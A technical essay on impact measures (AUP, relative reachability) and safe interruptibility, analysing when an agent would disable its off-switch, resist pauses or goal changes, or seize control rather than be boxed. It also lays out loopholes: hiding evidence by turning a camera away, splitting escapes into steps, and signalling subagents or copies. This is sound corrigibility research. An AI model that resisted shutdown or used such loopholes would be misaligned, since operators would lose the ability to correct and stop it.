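| Square 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Square 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Square 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Stepping right lowers the first two entries by 0.09 and 0.1. The third entry rises, but increases don't count, so the penalty is 0.19/3, or about 0.06. If the door locks, the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. With γ = 1, the ordinary step would have no penalty because the agent can reverse it.

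Every number in this table is a tenth of the attainable utility for an auxiliary reward that gives 1 for each step ending in that square. This is why Turner and colleagues call relative reachability a special case of AUP. To reproduce it, they give an AUP agent one auxiliary reward per state, limit the Q-values to between 0 and 1, count only decreases, and use the never-acted baseline. Calling it a special case slightly overstates AUP's generality, since the AUP formula itself counts increases as well as decreases. Krakovna and colleagues place both methods in a wider family, in which the penalty is a weighted sum of a function of the differences in value between the baseline and the current state. The values can be reachabilities or attainable utilities, and the function can count only decreases or all changes.

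Auxiliary rewards can also express goals other than reaching a particular state, such as making as many widgets as possible. Using them takes less computation than exact relative reachability, which needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for 1,000 states. AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

For the off-switch, however, it matters little whether the penalty uses states or rewards. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all their tests if it used AUP's baseline and deviation measure. So the case for using AUP to handle shutdown rests mainly on those two choices, which other impact measures could adopt.

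### Decreases, increases or both

Every attainable utility is zero after shutdown. So if an agent will be shut down unless it acts, avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities. If it will stay on unless it acts, shutting itself down lowers them. The three deviation measures therefore have different effects on the two acts, as this table shows for stepwise inaction.

| Changes that count | Penalty for avoiding a shutdown that is coming | Penalty for self-shutdown when none is coming |
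|---|---|---|
| Decreases only | None | Large |
| Increases only | Large | None |
| Both | Large | Large |

Under every measure, an agent that does nothing and accepts the default incurs no penalty. Where the table has "None", the agent's behavior depends only on its primary reward. Almost any primary reward gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, so counting only decreases does nothing to solve the shutdown problem. Agents less often have a reason to shut themselves down, but one might if it cannot reach its goal and loses 1 reward for every step it stays on. Counting only increases would also let the agent break machines and lock doors behind it without penalty, which defeats the penalty's original purpose.

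Relative reachability counts only decreases, which makes sense for a method aimed at side effects. AUP penalises increases too, although Turner and colleagues admit this seems odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. They argue that the agent must stay correctable, and that a penalty on decreases alone would miss an agent that hides in the factory to avoid correction, because hiding loses it none of its attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues tested the deviation measures with the never-acted baseline in a grid world where the agent can disable its off-switch. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agents disabled the switch when only decreases counted and left it alone when all changes counted. Turner and colleagues also found in their own tests that AUP fails if it counts only decreases.

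These results depend on a baseline that includes the coming shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' grid world, the shutdown happens if the agent does nothing from the start, so the never-acted baseline includes it. Suppose instead that operators decide to switch an agent off because it has spilt paint. If the agent had never acted, there would be no spilt paint and it would still be running. Compared with that world, shutdown is a large loss and escaping is no change, so an agent with the never-acted baseline has a reason to escape even if changes in both directions count. With stepwise inaction, the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing now. The operators have already decided to switch it off, so this baseline includes the shutdown, and escaping counts as a change.

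The starting-state baseline has the same problem, because the agent was running at the start. Every starting-state agent tested by Krakovna and colleagues left the off-switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, but the one tested by Turner and colleagues disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues also report that their result for the never-acted baseline does not carry over to a grid world where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Small details of how a programmer represents shutdown can evidently change the outcome.

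### The price of counting increases

In comments on TurnTrout's 2018 post, Krakovna wrote that the baseline determines whether an agent interferes with other people's activities or offsets its own. The deviation measure determines whether the agent has an incentive to survive and whether preventing an event has the same penalty as causing it. If all changes count, catching a falling vase has the same penalty as knocking over a standing one, but catching it has no penalty if only decreases count. The choice of deviation measure can't produce an agent that rescues vases but not itself, because both rescues raise attainable utility above the default.

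Krakovna worried that penalizing increases could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than it needs to for safety. She also pointed out that a shutdown button may be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Nothing in the grid world indicates which. An AUP agent would leave the button alone in both cases, and would also tend to accept a shutdown caused by a power fault or a thief.

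Turner regards the penalty on gains as the main point of the method. In a later review of his post, he called power-seeking, including self-preservation, the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, and proposed penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This seems the better position for shutdown, since an operator cannot rely on an agent that first judges whether the shutdown is legitimate. The loss of usefulness may also be smaller than Krakovna feared. Avoiding shutdown affects almost every goal, while saving a vase affects only the goals that involve vases. Some value of λ may therefore deter the agent from avoiding shutdown but still let it save the vase, depending on the auxiliary rewards and on how much the agent stands to gain from surviving.

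### Effects that the agent should undo

Two years later, Krakovna published *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* under the name Vika (2020). She argued that stepwise inaction goes too far in preventing offsetting, because some effects ought to be undone. For example, an agent going to the shops has to open the front door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the agent has no incentive to close it and strangers may walk in.

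Her other example is more serious. An agent driving a car must accelerate to reach its destination along a straight road, and the car then rolls on at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With a rollout, accelerating incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not the agent brakes later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on adds no penalty and braking probably does. The never-acted baseline would give the agent a reason to brake, because the pedestrian is unharmed if the car never moves.

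An agent should undo its effects unless they are part of its task. It should close the door but not put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna suggested building this distinction into the primary reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. The designer can then use the never-acted baseline and let the agent offset everything else. Where such a reward isn't practical, she proposed restarting the baseline each time the agent receives a reward for its task. The rescued vase is then part of the new baseline, while an open door still counts as a change until the next reward.

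Her proposal requires the agent to know how long ago the episode began, so that it can work out what the world would be like if it had never acted, whereas stepwise inaction needs only the previous state. Krakovna suggested two ways to avoid tracking the time: comparing the agent with one randomly chosen moment from the world where it never acted, or calculating a single penalty at the start for its whole course of action. The single penalty requires a complete model of the environment.

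In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) favour a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. They consider short-term offsetting mostly harmless and often useful. Reversing something from long ago is riskier, since people may have made decisions that depend on it. Effects that appear after the period ends would still not be penalised.

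All these alternatives bring back the shutdown problem of the never-acted baseline, at least for a time. If operators decide to stop the agent because of something it did since the baseline last restarted, the agent is still running in the baseline, so being stopped counts as an impact. A change that gives the agent a reason to close doors behind it may also give it a reason to avoid the people who come to switch it off.

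In the discussion below the post, a commenter proposed comparing both options with the present moment, so that braking would count as a small change and killing a pedestrian as a large one. Turner replied that he found this baseline attractive, but it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. The agent is already running, so letting someone switch it off would count as an enormous loss.

### What counts as doing nothing

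Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This is harmless for a robot standing in a warehouse, but an agent in the middle of a task may not be able to stop safely for even one step. Their example is a car on a winding road, where taking the no-op at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Naiff and Goel observe that the same problem affects any task that requires an unbroken series of actions.

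The distortion is worse if increases and decreases both count. Suppose two auxiliary goals each have an attainable utility of 10 while they remain possible and 0 otherwise. One requires a working car, and the other requires a working car with clean seats. The no-op wrecks the car and reduces both to 0. Driving carefully keeps both at 10, so the penalty is 20. Driving carefully but spilling coffee on the seats keeps only the first at 10, so the penalty is 10. The agent can halve its penalty by spilling the coffee. If the designer divides the penalty by the total attainable utility after the no-op, the scaled penalty also becomes enormous, because almost nothing is attainable after a crash.

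Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to supply the default action in each state, for the AUP agent to improve on. It is difficult to decide what this policy should contain. A policy trained to drive well already contains a good deal of human judgement about what ought to happen, whereas Krakovna holds that a baseline should describe what happens by default, since its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause.

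A default that improves driving may make shutdown less safe. With a literal no-op and a rollout, the agent incurs a large penalty for driving onto the winding road, because doing nothing from then on leads to a crash. This makes it a poor driver, but it discourages plans that become dangerous when someone switches the agent off. If the default is to follow the road, the car drives safely in the rollout, and that penalty disappears.

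The default also matters when stopping requires the agent's cooperation. If an operator cuts the power, the agent stops whatever its default policy is. But a car that is commanded to stop has to take several actions to pull over. The agent is penalised for departing from its default policy, so it is penalised for driving on if that policy pulls over on command, and for pulling over if that policy has learnt to ignore the command.

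## Working out what the agent does about an off-switch

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, utility functions score what the agent does and observes, and an agent observes nothing after shutdown. Turner's argument about the off-switch starts from the convention that every utility function must give this blank record a score of 0. All attainable utilities are therefore 0 after shutdown, including the utility for keeping a vase intact, even if the vase is safe.

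With almost any list of auxiliary goals, the agent receives a large penalty for disabling the switch when shutdown is coming. Turner argues that this penalty will usually outweigh whatever the agent could gain by staying on.

### Lemma 4 and Theorem 3

Turner calls an agent off-switch corrigible if it would rather do nothing than either avoid shutdown or shut itself down.

Lemma 4 states that if an agent would prefer doing nothing to the other two actions without AUP, it will still prefer doing nothing when the AUP penalty applies. Doing nothing has no penalty and the other actions' penalties cannot be negative, so subtracting the penalties can only make those actions less attractive relative to doing nothing. The lemma is meant to show that AUP does not make a safe agent unsafe. It does not cover an agent that already prefers to avoid shutdown.

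The lemma also requires that the agent's later actions have the same penalties whichever option it picks now, a condition the proof leaves out. Suppose a robot has a job worth 1, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off if it takes its time. If it leaves the switch alone, it can finish quickly by breaking through a wall, for a score of 1, or work slowly, for an expected score of 0.7. If it disables the switch first, the delay reduces the job's value to 0.9. Without penalties, the robot leaves the switch alone. Now suppose breaking the wall has a scaled penalty of 0.3 and disabling the switch has one of 0.15. Both ways of leaving the switch alone are then worth 0.7 and disabling it is worth 0.75, so the penalty for breaking the wall has given the robot a reason to disable its switch.

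Theorem 3 deals with an agent that does want to avoid shutdown. Suppose avoiding shutdown is the best action for its own goal, and staying on would let it achieve U more than it otherwise could. The agent then leaves the switch alone whenever

U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N · impact unit)

In the 2018 version, no plan can score more than 1, so U cannot exceed 1. If the right-hand side is above 1, the agent leaves the switch alone, whatever its goal. The theorem applies to anything that might disable the agent, including faults and accidents.

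The theorem depends on the upper limit of 1, because a scaled penalty of 2 would deter little if a plan could score 100. It also requires that the agent expect to be shut down if it does nothing, and that increases in attainable utility count toward the penalty. The budget must also be small enough. Turner proves in another lemma that no action's penalty can exceed 1 before scaling, so the guarantee for every agent can hold only if N times the impact unit is below 1.

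This leaves room for a large N. If making one paperclip has a penalty of one millionth and avoiding shutdown has a penalty of 0.5, the guarantee holds for any N below 500,000. The guarantee depends on whether the agent can do its job with fewer impact units than it would need to avoid shutdown. Turner expected that with cautious settings the right-hand side would almost always be far above 1, but he did not prove this. At the end of the post, he wrote that he did not claim AUP was yet safe for artificial general intelligence.

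### Three squares and a human

Turner's worked example also has three squares in a row, but no wire. The agent stands in the left square, and its goal is to be there. A human stands above the middle square, and the two take turns. The agent can do nothing, move, disable its off-switch or shut itself down. The human can do nothing or, if the agent hasn't disabled the switch, turn the agent off.

The penalty weights three goals equally: being in the left, middle and right squares. An agent that stays on can reach any square, so each attainable utility is 1 while it is on and 0 after shutdown. The budget is N = 1 and the impact unit is 0.5, so scaling doubles every penalty.

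The agent believes there is a 95% chance that the human will try to switch it off. Disabling the switch makes a difference only in those cases, so its penalty is

Penalty(disable) = 1/3 · 0.95 · (|0 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |0 − 1|) = 19/20

The scaled penalty for interfering with the switch is 1.9, which is more than any plan can earn, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Shutting itself down makes a difference only in the 5% of cases where the human would have left the agent on, so the penalty for that is 1/20, or 1/10 after scaling.

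The same calculation works for any other chance of shutdown.

| Chance that the human switches the agent off | Scaled penalty for disabling the switch | Scaled penalty for self-shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

In a variant called "Temptation", the agent's goal is to be in the right square, which it can reach only by first disabling the off-switch. The agent is certain that the human will switch it off. Turner again gives the scaled penalty as 1.9, but that is the figure for a 95% chance of shutdown, and with certainty it is 2. The conclusion is the same, because disabling the switch and walking to the right square scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, while doing nothing scores 0.

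In "Bad Priors", the agent starts by wrongly putting the chance of shutdown at 0.1%. The human now needs one turn to take out the switch and another to press it, so the agent always has a chance to act in between. At first, disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of only 0.002, but the agent stays put because it is already in the square it wants. Then it sees the human take out the switch and becomes almost certain of shutdown. Turner reuses the penalty of 1.9 here, although it should be close to 2, and the agent still does nothing. It does not try to bring about the future it had expected, because it recalculates the baseline at every step.

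### How the budget changes the outcome

Turner's example gives the penalties but does not compare them with what the agent would gain. The following calculation of that gain is not in his post. Suppose the agent's task is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it is shut down. With a 95% chance of shutdown, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.05. Disabling the switch raises that to 1, a gain of 0.95 before the penalty.

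| Budget N | Scaled penalty for disabling | Value of disabling | Value of doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.05 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Either |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.05 | Disables the switch |

The agent with N = 3 would disable the switch even if shutdown were unlikely. At a 0.1% chance of shutdown, the gain from disabling the switch falls to 0.001, but this still exceeds the scaled penalty, which falls to about 0.0007. If the agent in "Bad Priors" had this task and this budget, it would disable the switch at the start, before the human reached for it.

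Turner's choice of auxiliary goals also favours AUP, because the agent can achieve all three of them perfectly. If it could score only 0.3 on each, disabling the switch would have a penalty of 0.285, or 0.57 after scaling with N = 1. Disabling would then be worth 0.43 and doing nothing 0.05, so the agent would disable the switch even with the smaller budget.

One remedy is to use the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. An agent that has more to gain from staying on then also faces a larger penalty for disabling the switch. In this simple model, it leaves the switch alone whenever N times the impact unit is below 1, however much the task is worth. Turner suggested in 2018 that a designer might be able to ensure that such agents always meet the condition of Theorem 3.

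Past penalties also matter, because they count against any plan that includes an action but not against a plan of doing nothing. If the agent with N = 3 has already incurred scaled penalties of 0.4, disabling the switch is worth about −0.03, so the agent leaves the switch alone. An agent that has had little impact so far therefore has more of its budget left for resisting shutdown.

### Deference to the expected default

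With a small enough budget, an AUP agent defers to whatever it expects to happen if it does nothing. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner describes it as "respectful of the expected status quo". The agent has an incentive to keep the chance of shutdown exactly where it is, so it is not indifferent to shutdown. In the example with N = 1, lowering that chance by 10 percentage points gains the agent 0.1 on its task but incurs a scaled penalty of 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1. Raising the chance by the same amount gives a net loss of 0.3.

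The agent still does better on its task if it stays on. If lightning destroys the switch, the expected value of the task rises from 0.05 to 1, and the agent receives no penalty because it did nothing. Repairing the switch would bring back the risk of shutdown and add a penalty of 1.9, so the agent leaves it broken.

Deference is enough for the operators only if they can stop the agent without its help. Suppose a robot is in a locked warehouse with the only off-switch, and an operator outside asks it to open the door. If the robot does nothing, the door stays shut and the robot stays on. Opening the door would raise the chance of shutdown from about 0 to about 1, with a scaled penalty of 2. The robot's task already gives it a reason to refuse, and the penalty adds another. A smaller budget makes the robot safer around a switch that people can reach, but even less willing to help them reach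 one. The same problem arises with a button that only sends the agent a shutdown request. An agent that ignores the request fails the first criterion of Soares and colleagues, which requires it to shut down when someone presses the button. AUP therefore works best with a switch that cuts the power directly.

Wrong beliefs cause a different problem, because an agent that thinks shutdown is very unlikely has little reason to protect its off-switch. If it puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1%, destroying the switch has a scaled penalty of only 0.002 with N = 1. The agent will then remove a switch that is in its way if doing so saves time worth 0.01 on the task. When the human later decides to use the switch, it is gone, and the agent will stay on by default. "Bad Priors" turns out well because the agent has no reason to break the switch before the human takes it out.

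If the agent correctly expects to be shut down but the operator is making a mistake, such as switching off the wrong machine, AUP discourages the agent from saying so. A warning would lower the chance of shutdown, so AUP gives it the same kind of penalty as disabling the switch.

The right default is also unclear for an agent that has to keep itself running. A robot with a low battery will shut down if it does nothing, so plugging itself in counts as avoiding shutdown. When a reader asked about an agent that would "die" without food, Turner replied that he assumed the no-op keeps the agent on in a low-power state. Agents that need more than this would do nothing at all.

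Corrigibility includes accepting changes to one's goals, but the AUP penalty does little to stop an agent from resisting them. Turner wrote that AUP gives an agent no reason to want or to resist a change to its own goal, because its attainable utilities for the auxiliary goals do not depend on what its own goal is. But the agent's own goal still gives it a reason to resist, as Soares and colleagues pointed out. With an off-switch, the penalty can outweigh that reason because shutdown changes the attainable utilities. A new goal leaves them unchanged, so the agent is penalized only for the side effects of how it blocks the update, and it would probably do so if it only had to delete one email.

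### An agent that is about to go into a box

It is easy to miss that the penalty is measured against doing nothing. In the comments on Turner's post, a reader imagined an agent that could almost certainly seize control from humans, who will otherwise soon put it in a box where it can achieve much less. The reader asked whether seizing control or going into the box has the larger penalty, and guessed the box, since seizing control preserves the agent's abilities. Turner answered that seizing control does, because the agent goes into the box if it does nothing. Going in therefore has no penalty, while preventing it has a heavy one. Another reader traced the confusion to Turner's summary of impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, which leaves out the comparison with doing nothing.

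The first reader then raised a harder problem. If the agent waits, it can still seize control at the next step, so its attainable utilities after doing nothing are already very high. Seizing control now might raise them slightly, because the agent gets control sooner, or lower them slightly, because some options close, so the penalty could be tiny. Turner replied that even one extra step of control is worth a great deal compared with a paperclip. He also pointed to the second comparison in the 2018 version, which the agent makes after imagining that it waits for the rest of the plan, by which time an agent that did nothing is in the box.

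The reader objected that the agent might need several steps to escape. If it stopped after the first, the humans would switch it off, and the difference between being in a box and being off might be small. Turner was not worried, and an example helps to show why. Suppose the agent's attainable utilities average 1 outside the box, 0.1 inside it and 0 after shutdown. Escaping in one step has a penalty of 0.9. If the escape takes two steps, the first has a penalty of 0.1, since stopping there would lead to shutdown instead of the box. Shutdown is now the default, so the second step, which completes the escape, has a penalty of 1. The total is 1.1, so the agent gains nothing by dividing up the escape.

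In general, the penalties for the separate steps add up to at least the difference between the final outcome and doing nothing throughout, which is 0.9 here. The agent can avoid this only if its advantage no longer shows when it makes the comparison, for example because it has scheduled its own shutdown for later. As before, whether 0.9 deters the agent depends on the budget.

### Approval incentives

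If an AUP agent is penalised for any change in its chance of being shut down, it should also avoid behaviour that would make people want to switch it off. Turner called this effect "approval incentives". To strengthen it, he suggested that operators commit in advance to leaving the agent on until its period of operation ends, it reports that its impact unit has fallen to zero, or they see it behave badly. He speculated that the agent would then be much less likely to do things people disapprove of, even though nobody had told it what those things are.

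The advance commitment matters because the agent is penalized for lowering the chance of shutdown as well as for raising it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operators will switch off an idle agent, and good work would lower this to 1%. The agent would then be penalized for earning their trust. If the operators have promised to leave an idle agent on, the chance starts at 0 and can only rise. But the promise would also stop them from switching it off for ordinary reasons, such as saving power or installing a better model.

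The small budget that makes Theorem 3 hold can also make the effect too strong, because it increases the penalty for accidental changes to the chance of shutdown. If N times the impact unit is 0.001, an action that changes that chance by a tenth of a percentage point has a scaled penalty of 1 and uses up the budget. Almost any action might change people's minds by that much. A reader of the post by TurnTrout worried that people might be used to the small reference action but slightly more inclined to switch the agent off after any other action, in which case it could do nothing useful. Turner accepted that this might be true and said he went back and forth on whether it was a good thing. His post lists the resulting noise in the penalty as a possible flaw.

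Approval incentives also depend on what the operators find out. Turner noted that an agent would still do small, bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would notice, so it may try to make sure of this in advance. Suppose an action would raise the chance of shutdown from 0 to 0.4 if the operators saw it. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty would be 0.8. Hiding the evidence afterwards would lower the chance back to 0 and incur another 0.8, so AUP discourages it. But if the agent first turns a camera to the wall, and nobody minds, the chance of shutdown stays at 0 through both that step and the bad action, and neither is penalized for changing it. Turner listed concealment among the known ways to get around AUP and proposed an extra check that rejects actions that do not bring the agent's own goal closer.

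### Stopping an agent in the middle of a plan

Some plans are harmless only if the agent finishes them. Turner's example is juggling bombs, which is safe as long as a good juggler keeps going. His claim that AUP is shutdown-safe implies that it penalises such plans.

His argument relies on how the 2018 version evaluates a plan. If the plan is to open a door, cross a room and sit down, the agent first compares waiting after opening the door with waiting from the start. It then compares waiting after crossing the room with waiting after opening the door. The agent therefore penalizes each step for what would follow if it stopped there. If the first two penalties are 0.1 and 0.05, an agent that stops after crossing the room leaves its attainable utilities within 0.15 of where they would have been if it had never started. A plan that becomes disastrous when the agent pauses will usually exceed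 the budget at the step that creates the danger.

This supports a claim about an agent that waits. Turner extends the claim to an agent that someone has switched off, which assumes that standby and shutdown affect the world in the same way. That is not always true. A crane with an electromagnet can hold a car in the air on standby, but it drops the car if someone cuts the power.

The agent cannot correct for this by modeling shutdown instead of standby. After shutdown, every attainable utility is 0, whether the car is on the ground or on top of someone, so the penalty for lifting the car would be zero. Setting these utilities to 0 creates the large penalty for disabling an off-switch, but it also prevents AUP from measuring the damage that follows shutdown.

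As evidence for his claim, Turner cites a grid world called Beware of Dog, in which the agent must cross a moving dog's path to reach its goal without running the dog over. Stepping into the path has a large penalty because an agent that stopped there would cause a collision. The AUP agent waits until near the end of its plan, when it can step into the path without having to count a long wait there. A reader suspected the timing was a coincidence, but Turner tested longer plans and found that the agent still waited until near the end.

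The result is weaker support than it appears, because the agent avoids the penalty only by imagining a wait that ends before the dog arrives and assuming it can then move out of the way. If someone switched it off for good at that moment, it would stay in the dog's path. The grid world therefore shows that AUP discourages dangerous pauses within the period it considers, but also that shutdown could still do harm during some plans.

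Another gap is that an agent's operations can continue after its own shutdown. Turner left open whether this matters. One reader asked him whether an agent might make copies of itself without an off-switch, so that people would need longer to shut them all down. Turner's post argues informally that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one. But once the original agent is off, its attainable utilities are 0 whether or not the copies are running, so the penalty has to account for the copies while the original is still on.

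A similar problem arises with tasks that are dangerous to interrupt, such as driving a car through a tunnel. Turner suggested that an AUP agent working as a chauffeur would not drive, and would probably build a self-driving car that needed just one action to start. Stopping the agent after that would be safe, but the car would keep driving. Another reader pointed out that the car would be harder to interrupt than the agent.

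## Interruptions that end and shutdowns that come later

The basic AUP penalty compares attainable utilities one step ahead, so it works best when a shutdown is imminent and permanent. But operators often give warning before they switch a machine off, and they often switch it back on. Either practice can shrink the penalty for interfering with the switch to almost nothing.

### A shutdown two steps away

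Turner and colleagues describe an agent that shuts down for good unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is switched on. With γ = 0.996, the default in their experiments, an agent that stays on forever has an attainable utility of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

The second step is the agent's last chance to disable the switch. If it does so, its attainable utility is 250. If it does nothing, its attainable utility is 1, because it receives 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 249. This is divided by the attainable utility after doing nothing, which is 1, and multiplied by λ = 0.67. The result is a final penalty of about 167, which outweighs the task's single reward of 1.

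At the first step the agent loses nothing by waiting, because it can still disable the switch one step later. Doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.996 × 250 = 250, the same as disabling at once, so the penalty is 0. Turner and colleagues give a penalty of 1 because they value doing nothing at γ/(1 − γ) = 249. This leaves out the reward for the first step, during which the agent stays on whether or not it disables the switch. The difference hardly matters in practice, since a penalty of 1 divided by 249 and multiplied by 0.67 is less than 0.003. Other auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 may produce a small penalty, because disabling the switch a step later can delay an auxiliary goal. One step of delay changes an attainable utility by less than 1.

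An agent that acts early can therefore disable its switch with almost no penalty. For this reason, the version of AUP that uses only Q-learning disables the switch in Turner and colleagues' off-switch test.

### Rollouts and their horizon

Turner and colleagues fix this problem by using rollouts. The agent compares attainable utilities at the ends of two simulated runs, one that begins with the action and one in which it only does nothing. In the example, the first run ends with the agent still on and an attainable utility of 250. The second ends with the agent shut down and an attainable utility of 0. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is now 250.

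The scale would be 0 at the end of the second run, and the agent cannot divide by 0. If the designer instead uses the attainable utility after a single no-op, the scale is 250 and the scaled penalty is 1, so disabling the switch loses the agent 0.67 instead of 167. That is enough to deter the agent if finishing the task ends the episode and earns only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, but not if finishing has no penalty of its own, because the agent then gains 1 and loses only 0.67.

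Rollouts also require a model of the world, because the agent must predict what follows from its action and from a stretch of inactivity. A table of Q-values records how good each action is in each state, but not which state comes next. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models. Outside a grid world, the model would have to predict that a person will decide to press a button several steps from now. If it doesn't, both rollouts end with the agent switched on, and the penalty disappears again.

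The rollout must extend past the agent's last chance to prevent the shutdown. Suppose that chance comes at step 15 and the shutdown at step 20. A rollout that ends at step 9 gives an attainable utility of 250 in both runs, because the agent that has waited can still disable the switch. A rollout that ends at step 17 gives about 3 in the run where the agent waited and 250 in the other. Turner and colleagues ran theirs to step 9 and found that the length made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events.

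Their agents also planned only nine steps ahead, so a more distant shutdown gave them no reason to act. An agent that plans further than its rollouts reach has a reason to disable the switch, and it does best to do so while the shutdown is still beyond the rollouts' reach. With γ = 0.996, a reward 500 steps away still counts for 13% of its value, so the rollouts would have to cover hundreds of steps. In 2018 Turner suggested letting the agent look ahead to the end of a period as long as a century. He acknowledged that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of that period approaches.

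A shutdown that the agent cannot prevent causes the opposite problem. If it falls within the rollout, every run ends with attainable utilities of 0, so the agent incurs no penalty even for wrecking an expensive machine. The 2018 version prevents such damage, but only by making the agent inactive. Turner proved that an agent certain it will be shut down before the end of its period, whatever it does, will do nothing, because its impact unit falls to zero. A fixed retirement date would therefore remove the restraint from the later, rollout-based agent and make the 2018 agent useless. Comparing attainable utilities immediately after the action, as well as at the end of the rollout, would restore some of the restraint.

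*(In)action rollouts* identifies a loophole that longer rollouts do not close. A rollout shows what would happen if the agent returned to its default behaviour. A subagent can behave harmlessly in that imagined case but face almost no restrictions once it knows the agent is doing something else. The agent might tell it this with a signal that has no other effect on the world.

### A ten-step pause

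Operators interrupt machines for maintenance, upgrades and emergencies, and most of these halts are temporary. Turner and colleagues do not work out how AUP treats a temporary halt, so the calculations below are new applications of their formula.

Suppose the agent will be paused for ten steps, starting now, unless it prevents this. The auxiliary reward is again 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent accepts the pause, its attainable utility is 0.996¹⁰ × 250, or about 240. If it avoids the pause, its attainable utility stays at 250. The penalty for avoiding the pause is therefore 9.8, which scales to 9.8/240 = 0.041. At λ = 0.67, this subtracts about 0.027 from the agent's reward.

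Now suppose the agent could finish its task immediately for a reward of 1. After the pause, the same reward is worth 0.996¹⁰ = 0.961, so the agent avoids the pause to gain the extra 0.039.

In general, if the pause leaves the agent with a fraction f of its attainable utility, avoiding the pause gains 1 − f on the task and has a scaled penalty of (1 − f)/f, so the agent accepts the pause only if λ is greater than f.

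| Length of pause | Attainable utility if the agent accepts | Gain from avoiding | Cost of avoiding at λ = 0.67 | λ above which the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 249 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| 10 steps | 240 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.96 |
| 100 steps | 167 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 steps | 4.5 | 0.98 | 36 | 0.02 |

With the default λ, the agent resists interruptions shorter than about 100 steps and accepts longer ones. Brief interruptions are the harder case because the gain and the scaled penalty shrink at almost the same rate, so the outcome depends on λ. For long interruptions, the scale approaches zero and the scaled penalty grows without limit, while the agent can lose at most the task's full value of 1.

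These figures depend on four assumptions: this is the agent's last chance to avoid the pause, avoiding it takes no extra time, the agent earns nothing on either reward while paused, and finishing the task has no penalty. If finishing ends the episode, the penalty reduces the task's value to 1 − λ. The agent then accepts the ten-step pause whenever λ is above about 0.49, so the default setting would be safe.

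The result changes much more if the task gives a reward of 1 on every step. The task's value is then 250, and the agent accepts the pause only if λ is above 240. At λ = 240, one step sideways in the three-square world, which has a scaled penalty of 0.004, would reduce the agent's reward by nearly 1.

The same switch can stop the agent permanently, so an agent that breaks it to avoid a pause also removes the small chance of a permanent shutdown. The penalty reflects this, but only in proportion to that chance. In the ten-step example with λ = 0.67, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it thinks the press is at least 30% likely to be permanent.

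Rollouts make the problem worse, because if a rollout lasts longer than the pause, the agent is on again at the end of both runs. Its attainable utility is then 250 in each, so the penalty for avoiding the pause is 0. A comparison immediately after the action detects a pause that is about to begin, but misses one that the agent could still avoid later. To detect both, the agent would have to compare the two runs at every step, including those when it is paused in one run and active in the other.

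### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong start with what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A robot that treats these interventions as part of its task learns to stay indoors.

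"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as a temporary override, in which another policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, chooses the agent's actions. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

One of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs uses a world with two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, or move to the second and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. But in the second state, an operator interrupts the agent at least half the time and makes it take an action that earns 0. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for the interruptions stays in the first state.

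Q-learning values the step into the second state using the best action available there. That action is worth 2 whether or not the operator allows it, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next. If that is the forced action, worth 1, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. When the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, and it learns to avoid the second state. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the formula with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

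Their guarantee for Q-learning requires that the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action. An operator who always stopped it at the same point would prevent this, so overrides must sometimes fail during training, at a rate that falls towards zero over time.

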